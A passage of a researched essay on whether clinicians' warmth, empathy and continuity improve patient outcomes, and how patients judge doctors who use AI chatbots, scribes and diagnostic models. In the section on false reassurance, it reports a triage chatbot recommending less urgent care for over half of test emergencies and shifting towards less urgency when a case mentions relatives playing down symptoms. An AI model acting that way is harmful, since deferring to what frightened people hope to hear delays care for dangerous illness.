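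A later review by Howick and colleagues looked more narrowly at empathy. According to *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations*, it included seven randomised trials of clinicians trained to show more empathy, and found a pooled SMD of 0.18 in their favour, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.32. One of the seven trials measured satisfaction after a consultation, so the pooled effect isn't purely on health either. The benefits may also be short-lived, since the trials often measured outcomes straight after the visit and never more than three weeks later.

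### Adding warmth to a fake treatment

The most striking result comes from a trial in which nobody received a real treatment. Kaptchuk and colleagues, in *Components of placebo effect* (2008), randomly assigned 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, the condition Chida had diagnosed as a student, to one of three groups. One group stayed on a waiting list. Another had sham acupuncture, with needles that only seemed to pierce the skin, from a practitioner who kept conversation to a minimum. The last group had the same sham acupuncture from a practitioner who was warm, attentive and confident. These were the results after three weeks:

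| Measure | Waiting list | Sham acupuncture | Sham acupuncture with a warm practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with adequate relief | 28% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall improvement (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Improvement in symptom severity score | 30 | 42 | 82 |
| Improvement in quality of life score | 3.6 | 4.1 | 9.3 |

For every five or six patients treated by the warm practitioner, one more had adequate relief than with the silent one. The difference in overall improvement between the two practitioners was an SMD of about 0.5, nearly five times the figure from Kelley and colleagues. The needles alone did little for symptom severity or quality of life, and most of the improvement in both came with the practitioner's manner. Results were similar after six weeks.

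This is strong evidence that the way a practitioner behaves can change how ill people feel, but weaker evidence about ordinary medicine. The silent practitioners told patients that they weren't allowed to converse with them, which is colder than nearly all doctors are. The warm practitioners also spent more time with each patient and talked about their experience with the treatment, so the effect of warmth can't be separated from the effects of attention and confidence. The patients reported all the results themselves, which is reasonable for irritable bowel syndrome because it is defined by its symptoms, but nobody should expect a tumour to respond in the same way.

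A friendly manner can also improve the results of real treatments. Howe and colleagues describe a trial by Fuentes and colleagues in which 117 people with chronic low back pain received either a mild electrical therapy or a sham version. Both had better results when the therapist was friendly and talkative. But patients in the friendly condition spent about 30 minutes with the therapist and the others about five, so the extra time together may have helped as much as the therapist's manner.

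An experiment at Stanford (Howe, Goyer and Crum, 2017), described in *The placebo effect is amplified when doctors appear likeable and competent* (Jarrett, 2017), kept the time equal. A woman acting as the doctor pricked the skin of 164 healthy volunteers with histamine, which raises an itchy bump, and then applied a cream with no active ingredient. She told some that the cream would reduce the reaction and others that it would worsen it. She was warm with some, introducing herself and using their names, and cold with others. She also varied how competent she seemed, for example by fumbling her words or putting a blood pressure cuff on upside down.

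When she was both warm and competent, the bump shrank more in people she had promised relief than in people she had warned of a worse reaction. When she was neither, what she said made no difference. Being only warm or only competent had an intermediate effect, with no detectable difference between the two. So warmth seems to have worked by making a message more believable, and competence did this about as well. An AI that patients regard as highly competent but not especially warm might therefore still have some of this effect.

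The person who measured the bumps didn't know which treatment each volunteer had received, so politeness towards a nice doctor can't fully explain the result. But the study involved only healthy people, one actor and a few minutes of itching. Jarrett also notes that the researchers had expected a doctor's warnings to do more harm if she was warm and competent, but they found no sign of this.

Howe and colleagues describe a trial in which Rakel and colleagues randomly assigned people with colds to an ordinary visit or an enhanced one with more empathy, eye contact, encouragement and information. The enhanced visit made colds shorter and milder and raised two measures of immune activity. Patients in that group also got written advice on looking after themselves, which may explain some of the benefit.

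### Warm doctors and back pain

Trials rarely last long enough to show what years with a kind doctor might do, so researchers also follow patients who are already seeing a doctor. In *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes*, Licciardone, Tran and colleagues (2024) studied 1,470 American adults with chronic low back pain. Each patient scored their doctor on CARE, the ten-question empathy scale. The researchers called doctors who scored 30 or more "very empathic" and the rest "slightly empathic".

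Over the next year, patients of the very empathic doctors did better on every measure. After adjustment for age, education, other illnesses and treatment, their average pain was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for the others. Their disability score was 14.9 out of 24, compared with 16.8. The SMDs ranged from 0.21 to 0.30.

This is a correlation, and the cause could easily run the other way. People in worse pain may give their doctor lower marks, either because the doctor hasn't helped or because pain makes them see everything more negatively. Licciardone and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out. They chose not to adjust for patients' pain at the start of the study, because a kind doctor might already have reduced it.

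If the warmer doctors were still making their patients better, the gap between the groups should have widened during the year, but the study detected no widening. The doctors may already have done most of the good they could, since two-thirds of patients had been in pain for more than five years. But a gap that was there at the start and stayed the same would also appear if patients' pain affected how they rated their doctors.

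Licciardone and colleagues also report that empathy had a stronger link with good outcomes than opioids, back surgery or treatments such as massage did. That comparison shows very little, because doctors give opioids and surgery mostly to people with bad backs, who will tend to report more pain whether or not the treatment helped.

### Seeing the same doctor for years

The figures for continuity, meaning that a patient keeps seeing the same doctor, are much larger. Engström, André and colleagues (2025), in *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, reviewed 18 studies covering more than 15 million patients of general practitioners (GPs). They estimate that higher continuity probably reduces early deaths and hospital admissions by 10% to 15%, and emergency department visits by 10% to 20%. In one Norwegian study, compared with patients in their first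 year with a GP, those who had been with theirs for two or three years had 8% lower odds of dying, and those who had stayed more than 15 years had 25% lower odds.

All 18 studies were observational. People who become seriously ill may see many different doctors, so low continuity could be a result of their illness rather than a cause of their death. Eight of the studies guarded against this by measuring continuity in one period and outcomes in a later one. So did *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality*, another Norwegian study. It found that people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a serious lung condition, were 47% more likely to die within two years if they had seen their own GP for less than a quarter of their visits about it than if they had done so for at least three-quarters. Using separate periods helps, but illness could still affect both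 continuity and deaths because a patient's health can decline for years. Practices that offer continuity may also be better staffed and run.

Even if continuity does save lives, warmth may not be the reason. A GP who has seen someone 30 times knows how they normally look and can tell when something is wrong. Patients trust a familiar doctor more, and the doctor feels more responsible for them. Engström and colleagues cite a finding that patients needed eight consultations to have an even chance of feeling that the relationship was "deep". They also distinguish this kind of continuity from informational continuity, which only requires that whoever treats the patient can see what happened before. A chatbot with a patient's whole record could provide informational continuity, but these studies don't show how much of the benefit would come with it.

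### Comfort without an explanation

Most trials mix emotional and informational reassurance. *Healing in a Social Context* describes a 2001 review by Di Blasi and colleagues that found 25 trials of how a practitioner's approach affected health. Four combined information with warmth, and their results suggested that patients did better than with neutral care, but none of the 25 trials varied warmth alone.

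Pincus and colleagues tried to separate explanation from emotional reassurance in 16 observational studies of primary care. Most of these studies covered mixed groups of patients, many of whom probably had pain or other symptoms with no clear physical cause. Eight studies linked explanation to patients leaving the consultation more satisfied, less worried or better able to cope, seven to fewer symptoms later, and three to less use of health services. Emotional reassurance was linked to higher satisfaction in some studies and lower satisfaction in others. Three of the better studies linked it to more symptoms or less improvement at follow-up, and one of the three also linked it to a lower likelihood of returning to work.

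One objection is that doctors comfort the patients who are in the worst state. Two of those three studies adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, and the third found no link between the doctor's communication and pain at the start. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, since a doctor can see despair that doesn't show up in a symptom score.

Coia and Morley's idea that the effect of warm words soon wears off would explain this. When the pain comes back, the doctor isn't there, and a patient who was given only warm words knows no more about it than before. A patient who has learned why their back hurts and when to see the doctor again can still use that knowledge.

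However, *Testing a Model of Consultation-based Reassurance and Back Pain Outcomes*, a later study, found that back pain patients who had received general reassuring remarks felt more able to cope and had slightly less pain three months later, though no less disability. This too is only a correlation, and doctors may be more cheerful with patients they expect to recover.

Randomised trials provide some evidence that explanation helps patients. *Effect of Primary Care-Based Education on Reassurance in Patients* (Traeger et al., 2015) pooled 14 controlled trials, most or all of them randomised, with 4,872 people who had recent low back pain. Education reduced patients' worry by a standardised mean difference of 0.21 in the short term and 0.15 in the long term. It also slightly reduced visits, by one for every 17 patients taught. Education reassured patients more when a physician gave it than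 when a nurse or physiotherapist did. This favours doctors, but it comes from comparing different trials, so it isn't a randomised result.

However, most of the trials didn't directly measure whether patients felt reassured. *Patient education materials for non-specific low back pain and sciatica* criticises the analysis for combining measures of anxiety, fear of movement and catastrophising into a single measure of reassurance. It analysed such measures separately and found that most of the benefits weren't statistically significant.

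A later trial led by Traeger (2018) compared explanation with listening in people with acute back pain, all of whom received the recommended first-line care. Some then had two hours of education about pain, while the others spent the same time with a clinician who listened actively but gave no information or advice. Education didn't reduce pain any more than listening did. But Pullen, who reported on the trial for *The Rheumatologist*, notes that after a week the educated patients were more confident than the others that nothing serious was causing their pain. Since everyone had already had basic advice, the trial provides little evidence about patients who are told nothing at all.

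Simply telling patients that all is well often does little to reassure them. *‘No need to worry’* reports that studies of such statements, for example about normal test results, found that they had no effect on anxiety, reduced it briefly or even increased it. Rolfe and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of tests for people who were unlikely to have a serious disease, and a commentary on their review is titled *normal tests do not reassure* (2013).

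Explanation has better evidence behind it than other parts of reassurance, and it loses the least effect when the reader knows a machine wrote it. For the comparison with AI, this matters more than the small average effect of warmth. A chatbot can explain a scan report at any hour and repeat the explanation when asked.

### Whether a chatbot can have such effects

Doctors may not need touch or eye contact for their empathy to help patients. *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations* found that patients who rated their GP as more empathic also reported more improvement in their symptoms, and that the link was about as strong by telephone as face to face. The study covered only human GPs, and it was cross-sectional, meaning patients gave both ratings at the same time, so those who felt better may have rated their GP more generously.

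Heinz and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known trial of an AI with clinical outcomes in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They tested Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth College team had trained on therapy conversations written for the purpose. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Symptoms improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list, by an SMD of about 0.8 to 0.9 for depression and anxiety and 0.6 to 0.8 for eating disorders. People used Therabot for more than six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

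These effects are several times larger than anything Kelley and colleagues found, but the two can't be compared directly because Kelley and colleagues left out mental health care. Talking is the treatment for depression, whereas for diabetes or a broken hip it is an addition to the treatment. A waiting list is also easy to outperform. In the irritable bowel trial, fake acupuncture from a nearly silent practitioner did better than a waiting list by 16 percentage points. Therabot's users got exercises, attention, something to do each day and a reason to expect improvement, and any of these could have helped them.

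The trial therefore shows that people can get better by talking to something they know is a machine, but it does not show whether the machine's warmth helped. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people a warm or a neutral version of the same chatbot with the same advice. For physical illness, they could repeat the sham acupuncture trial with a chatbot doing the talking. Staff in the Therabot trial also monitored conversations and stepped in when something went wrong, a safeguard that people using an ordinary chatbot alone don't have.

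### When reassurance is wrong

If warmth makes a message more believable, it should make false messages more believable too. A patient with a dangerous illness who hears that it is nothing serious may stay at home, and a kind, clear voice makes this more likely. Wrongly ruling out serious disease is the most harmful error in informational reassurance.

Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people make medical decisions with a chatbot's help. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a comparison group used their usual methods, such as a search engine. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time.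 People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2%, no better than the comparison group.

Much of the model's knowledge did not reach the people using it. They left out symptoms that mattered and often missed the model's correct suggestions. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

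All three models are from 2024, and newer ones may well be better at asking for what people forget to mention. Google's AMIE, which ran on later models, led the questioning. No supervising doctor in Boston had to interrupt it, though one stepped in afterwards to rule out an emergency. The people in Bean's study were acting out scenarios, so they may have tried less hard than people with real symptoms.

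ChatGPT Health, a newer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, did badly in a different kind of test. Ashwin Ramaswamy, the urologist who said that patients turn to AI for relief from uncertainty, led the evaluation at Mount Sinai in New York. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and varied the details to get 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, the system recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told some patients whose breathing was failing, or who had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours.

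The system's advice on borderline cases was also much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when a case mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. Frightened people often mention such reassurance because they hope to hear that it was right.

The 52% depends on which cases the researchers wrote, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT Health gets real emergencies wrong. A set with more textbook strokes would have produced a lower figure. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. Still, the failures came in less obvious emergencies, where patients most need good advice.

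Doctors also give false reassurance, but nobody counts it directly, and the nearest figures are for missed or wrong diagnoses. Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), in *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, estimated that about 5% of American adults, or 12 million people, experience one each year outside hospital, and that about half of these errors could cause harm. A 2022 review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, estimated that 5.7% of emergency visits involve a diagnostic error and that emergency doctors miss about 17% of strokes.

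The 5% figure covers everyone who sees a doctor, most of whom have nothing dangerous, while the 52% figure covers only emergencies, many of them chosen to be difficult. Comparing the two therefore does not show that doctors are ten times safer. The 17% for strokes is a closer comparison, but it comes from real patients whom doctors could examine and scan. A fair test would give doctors the same written cases.

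A doctor's kindness can delay diagnosis. Engström and colleagues warn that GPs who have grown close to a patient may become reluctant to raise a difficult subject, and so find an illness later than an unfamiliar doctor would.

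## How patients judge a doctor who uses AI

A doctor who checks a chatbot's advice might catch its false reassurance and could also comfort the patient, which is roughly the combination Topol hopes for. This works only if patients trust the doctor about as much as they would without the software, and in most experiments they trust the doctor somewhat less. Researchers use the term *AI-use penalty* for the lower ratings people give a doctor when they learn that the doctor uses AI.

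### Advertisements that mention AI

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for made-up family doctors. Some people saw a version that didn't mention AI. Others saw one that said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. These are the average ratings out of 5:

| What the advertisement mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
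|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI slightly lowered every rating. The largest drop was in willingness to book with a doctor who used AI for treatment, with a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.41. This means that if one person were picked at random from those who saw no mention of AI and another from those who saw the treatment version, the first would be more willing to book about 61% of the time.

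The result for administration is the hardest to reconcile with Topol's argument. Software that does the paperwork should leave a doctor more time for patients, yet people expected a doctor who used it to be less empathic. Ratings didn't differ significantly between the three uses, so people may have reacted to the word "AI", one of the few details in the advertisement, without thinking much about what the doctor would do with it.

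*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 1,030 American adults, run in November 2025. This time the doctor either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or "never" did. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book with them, recommend them or follow their treatment plans. Participants would also travel less far, wait fewer days and pay less for an appointment with them.

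The penalty was weaker when people had to give a number. A rough conversion of the published statistics gives an SMD of about 0.55 for willingness to book, 0.3 for days of waiting and 0.2 for price. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because people's guesses about prices and waiting times vary widely for reasons unrelated to AI.

The drop in willingness to book looks larger than in the earlier experiment, but the two experiments used different comparisons, so this doesn't show that attitudes hardened during 2025. The earlier comparison was with a doctor who said nothing about AI. Here it was with a doctor who promised never to use AI, which may attract people who dislike it. Few doctors could honestly make that promise now, since most American doctors already use at least one AI tool.

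People under 45 penalised AI use more than older people did on every measure except wanting a second opinion. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs replicating. But the result fits the Pew finding that adults under 30 have become more pessimistic about medical AI, and is a reason to doubt that the penalty will fade as younger patients replace older ones.

### Colleagues are harsher

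Doctors seem to judge each other more severely than the public does. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a doctor who prescribes a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The prescription was always the same, but the clinicians rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 out of 7 when the story didn't mention AI, 4.99 when the doctor used AI to check the decision, and 3.79 when AI was the main tool for making it.

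Those gaps are SMDs of about 0.6 and 1.5, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for competence in the first advertising experiment. The comparison is rough because no advertisement said that AI led the decision. The same clinicians thought such tools were moderately useful for accuracy, so they apparently approve of the tools but think less of a colleague who needs them. They answered in the summer of 2024, when fewer doctors used AI. The invitation went to a mailing list of about 4,000, so those who replied may have held unusually strong views.

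This matters to patients because they often find a specialist through another doctor's recommendation. A doctor who fears for their reputation also has a reason to hide AI use from everyone, including patients.

### Who seems to be deciding

*More AI, Less Care-Seeking?* (Jiang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,790 people in China to imagine consulting Dr Zhang, a family doctor with 15 years' experience, about a persistent headache. The study varied how much Dr Zhang relied on AI, and whether the AI was a general LLM such as ChatGPT or one built for medicine. Participants rated their willingness to stay with the doctor from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.94 when Dr Zhang used no AI.

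| What Dr Zhang did | General LLM | Medical LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI organise records or flag abnormal results, and made the decision | 5.24 | 5.58 |
| Considered the AI's suggestions and checked them | 5.19 | 5.38 |
| Followed the AI's plan | 4.16 | 4.66 |

Once Dr Zhang used AI at all, letting it suggest a diagnosis lowered ratings very little further, provided Dr Zhang checked it. Handing over the decision lowered them by another 0.7 to 1.0 points, though the average stayed slightly above the middle of the scale. We would expect this drop from the argument from responsibility, since a doctor who simply carries out the software's plan can't really answer for it.

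The last row is an extreme case, because few doctors would tell a patient they had decided to follow the software completely. The respondents were mostly graduates, with an average age of 30, who had found the survey online or through people they knew. The medical LLM's advantage may not come from its name alone, because the scenarios also linked it to clinical guidelines and authoritative databases.

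When the doctor consults the AI matters too. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany, in which 489 and 570 people imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions, software only highlighted features in a picture of the retina. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis. In the first experiment, the suggested diagnosis lowered trust in the doctor's decision from 5.37 to 5.00 out of 7 and made people more inclined to think that their individual circumstances would be overlooked. It had no significant effect on whether they would follow the advice.

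In the second experiment, the suggested diagnosis lowered trust only when the doctor looked at it alongside the picture. When the doctor had examined the picture first, people trusted the decision about as much as when the software had only highlighted features. In written comments, they worried that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, an effect researchers call *automation bias*.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

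A doctor who judges independently will sometimes reach a different conclusion from the AI. In Chen, Sun and colleagues' *When AI Disagrees* (2026), 135 American adults had an online session about stress with "Dr Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant. When the assistant disagreed, people saw more medical uncertainty and trusted Dr Alex less. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but thought Dr Alex lazier. (Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* links the laziness to disagreement, which contradicts the study's abstract.)

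When a doctor disagreed with the AI, people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans had more doubts. If AI's reputation keeps improving, doctors may increasingly need to explain why they overrule it.

Dr Alex, a chatbot playing a doctor, is a poor substitute for a doctor the patient has met. Evidence from patients who consulted AI on their own is more encouraging. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that people who thought the AI and their doctor agreed tended to trust the doctor more. Disagreement was uncommon, and when it happened, patients rarely sided with the AI. Most asked the doctor to clarify, reconsidered the AI's answer in light of the doctor's explanation, or saw another doctor. The link between agreement and trust is a correlation, and people who already trust their doctor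 may be quicker to see agreement.

The researchers behind Dr Alex differ slightly on what a doctor should tell a patient when the AI reaches a different conclusion from the doctor's. Chen suggests mentioning that a tool has highlighted a few points worth exploring. Sundar prefers to acknowledge the disagreement and explain it, for instance by saying that the AI learned mostly from white Western patients and this patient is neither white nor Western. Sundar's advice seems better, because a patient who hears only about "a few points" can't tell that the AI and the doctor disagreed.

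### A doctor the patient already knows

The doctor was a stranger in all of these experiments. Schaffernak and colleagues set their stories in a new clinic, or had the regular doctor away on leave, to keep people from thinking of their own doctor. Real patients often know much more about their doctor than whether the doctor uses AI.

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 patients with localised prostate cancer at a Belgian university hospital about a tool that would combine blood tests, medical history and a scan to assess whether a patient needed a biopsy. 45% said they would use it, 45% were unsure and 10% said they would not. Among the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, 52% were highly concerned about losing human connection and 48% about errors and who would be responsible for them.

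The 16 patients interviewed placed their trust in the doctor and accepted AI software if the doctor vouched for it. "Responsibility must not be left unclear," one said. Patients found errors by AI harder to accept than errors by a doctor. Some asked for more information so that they could take part in the decision, while others were content to rely on their doctor.

This suggests that patients can trust a tool more when a doctor they trust uses it. Brodeur and colleagues say much the same about their Boston patients, citing earlier research in which trust in medical AI came from relationships with clinicians. But the Liège study didn't compare patients who knew their doctor with patients who didn't, and most of its patients had never knowingly encountered AI in their own diagnosis. Familiarity could also make a patient's reaction worse, if after 20 years they feel that their doctor has started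 passing them on to a machine. An experiment in which patients' own doctors did or didn't mention AI would test this better than another study using advertisements.

### Messages that AI drafts

Some patients already receive replies to their messages that were drafted by AI. The Duke University survey in which people mildly preferred AI's drafts, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, also varied what people were told about who wrote the message. When they were told it was AI, their satisfaction on a five-point scale was 0.13 points lower than when they were told it was a human, and 0.09 points lower than when they were told nothing.

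Both drops are smaller than the 0.30 points by which AI drafts beat human ones. If the effects add up, an honestly labeled AI draft would score 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17 points higher than an honestly labeled human message. For routine messages, then, using AI and disclosing it seems to reduce patient satisfaction little or not at all.

The respondents, who answered in late 2023, belonged to a patient advisory committee, had a median age of 57 and were mostly graduates, so other patients might mind a doctor's use of AI more. Each label also named a single author, but a doctor is supposed to check and edit an AI draft before sending it, so a patient could reasonably regard the result as the doctor's message.

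### Software that takes the notes

Many doctors now use an *AI scribe*, software that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. These scribes are the best available test of Topol's hope, because they let the doctor look at the patient instead of typing.

Doctors look at their patients more when they use an AI scribe. For *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026), observers timed eye contact in 169 consultations with nine clinicians in Singapore. Clinicians looked at the patient for 69.6% of the visit without the scribe and 77.1% with it. Visits averaged 11.5 minutes without the scribe and 10.9 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Eye contact therefore rose from about 8.0 minutes to 8.4, a gain of perhaps 25 seconds per visit. The clinicians were experienced users who chose which session to use the scribe in, and they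 knew they were being observed.

Of 39 patients surveyed there, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more. The survey left out patients whose doctors thought them unsuitable, for example because they had just received a poor prognosis. A doctor's full attention probably matters most for those patients.

Large patient surveys show much less change. *Patient Perspectives on Ambient AI* (Rabbani, Stults and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 50,000 surveys from Sutter Health, an American health system, and found no significant link between AI scribes and patients' willingness to recommend the clinician. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in Hawaii, found no change in satisfaction either. *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience* (Patel, Stout and colleagues, 2026) compared 8,120 Emory University patients' answers on six aspects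 of their visit. Only satisfaction with the time spent improved, and only slightly. If the technology had no real effect, six independent comparisons would still have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level.

The better results mostly concern listening. In the emergency departments covered by *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening when the clinician used AI, compared with 76.6% when the clinician did not, but patients whose clinician used AI were no more likely to recommend the department. Davis, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Documentation and Patient Satisfaction in Outpatient Care*, followed 49 clinicians in Rochester, New York, whose score for showing concern about patients' worries rose from 94.3 to 96.2 out of 100 after they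 started using an AI scribe. However, the study had no comparison group, and the score rose more among clinicians who used the scribe in fewer than half their visits, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the software were responsible.

Patients mostly accept AI scribes, whether or not they improve the visit. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) reports a Stanford survey of 2,202 patients after visits with a scribe. About 74% wanted the clinician to use it again and 19% didn't. Most were over 70, so old age evidently doesn't prevent acceptance. But the survey left out patients who had declined to be recorded.

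Randomised evidence on patients is still missing. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two scribes or neither, but studied the doctors' workload and burnout. UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) registers a follow-up that will compare how patients rated the same doctors for listening, explaining, respect and time. The registry entry, last edited in January 2026, lists no results.

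### Where the saved minutes went

Sparrow and Hatherley predicted that clinics would fill the time that AI saves with more appointments. This has happened on a small scale. The University of California, San Francisco, found that doctors who adopted AI scribes saw 0.80 more patients a week (2.8%) than those who didn't. Their billable work rose by 5.8%, so they must also have billed more per visit, perhaps because the notes recorded more of what they did.

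In a study of five American health systems, clinicians who used an AI scribe in at least half their visits spent 27.3 fewer minutes on notes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments and delivered one more visit a week, according to TechTarget. A doctor with 24 hours of appointments a week would save about 82 minutes, and the extra visit might take 20 or 30 of them. Some of the remaining time went on other work in the records, because total time there fell by only 21.3 minutes per eight hours. These figures don't measure how much time went on conversation, and in Singapore the visits were no longer than before.

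The pressure to add visits may grow once health systems have to pay for AI scribes. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes the researchers' warning that health systems "risk squandering" the benefit if they add visits to pay for the software.

Patients could still gain if doctors are less worn out. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. If Perry is right that empathy is tiring, these clinicians may have more empathy for their patients. Some doctors report a benefit, including one in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* who says, "My mental health patients feel they're more heard." The patient surveys suggest that any gain is modest.

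### Whether doctors should tell patients

Disclosing AI use can lower a doctor's ratings. In Reis and colleagues' 2025 experiment, doctors who didn't mention AI were rated higher than those who said they used it, even if only for administrative work. At Duke, messages written by AI were rated slightly higher when that wasn't disclosed. The Duke researchers still recommend disclosure because it respects patients' autonomy. Patients can't object to something they don't know about, and Pew found that most Americans want their provider to tell them.

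Some patients will object to an AI scribe only after the visit. A doctor in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* describes two patients who were happy with the scribe during the visit, then read their notes, felt uncomfortable and asked the doctor never to use it again. Disclosure didn't prevent their discomfort, but they had agreed to the recording and knew what to refuse next time. A patient who discovered an undisclosed recording would have a much better reason to stop trusting the doctor.

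The strongest argument for not telling patients about AI use is that disclosure might lead them to ignore good advice. The evidence on this conflicts. People in the 2026 advertising experiment were less willing to follow a treatment plan from a doctor who used AI, but the German experiments found no significant effect on following advice. Even if disclosure does have this effect, concealing AI use is risky because it protects trust only until the patient finds out. Secrecy by some doctors could also make patients doubt messages that other doctors wrote themselves.

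Disclosing AI use might lower patients' opinion of a doctor less if every doctor did it. An advertisement that mentions AI makes one doctor stand out from others who appear not to use it, and universal disclosure would remove that contrast. Nobody seems to have tested this.

How doctors describe their use of AI probably matters too. "I use AI" leaves patients to guess whether it types the notes or chooses the drugs, and many seem to guess wrong. "The software drafts my notes and I correct them" is more informative, and so is "I looked at your scan before I saw what the computer suggested." The German results give doctors a motive to say they looked at the scan first, whether or not they did. They also give doctors a motive to work in that order because patients like it, even if another way of using the software would produce a better diagnosis.

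## What a doctor adds once a model can diagnose

Patients' trust in a doctor who uses AI matters for their health only if the doctor decides better than the AI would alone. That was safe to assume when models were worse than doctors at diagnosis, but models now do better than doctors on most published tests.

### What the models can do

A recent example is Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which the company's researchers described in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for physicians.

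The test was closer to real practice than the multiple-choice questions researchers used to set for models. In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain that whoever is making the diagnosis starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests step by step. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case notes and makes up a realistic result if the notes contain none. Another program marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO chooses its next question by simulating a panel of clinical experts working on the case together.

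The hard cases probably make general physicians look worse than they are in practice. All 304 came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and a general physician who saw one at work would consult a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the comparison included no specialist teams. This objection is much weaker for the emergency cases, where the gap was still 33 points. No real patients took part, so the study can't show whether anyone would be healthier. Microsoft plans to have patients at a Boston hospital talk to MAI-DxO and compare its assessments with those of physicians, but hasn't given a start date.

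Two papers published in *Nature* in June 2026 went beyond diagnosis to examine what should happen next. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026) tested a new version of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, against 21 primary care doctors. Patient actors played 100 scenarios, each spread over several visits. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary whose supplement tabulates these studies, 95% of AMIE's plans for the first visit were appropriate overall, compared with 72% of the doctors' plans. AMIE was also more precise about tests and treatments and followed clinical guidelines more closely.

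The researchers had designed the scenarios around guidelines, so keeping to them was bound to help. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), the computational biologist Alfonso Valencia warns that following guidelines so closely may or may not help real patients, who often need a more flexible approach. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that the new paper doesn't address the earlier finding that doctors' plans in the Boston clinic were more practical and cheaper than AMIE's.

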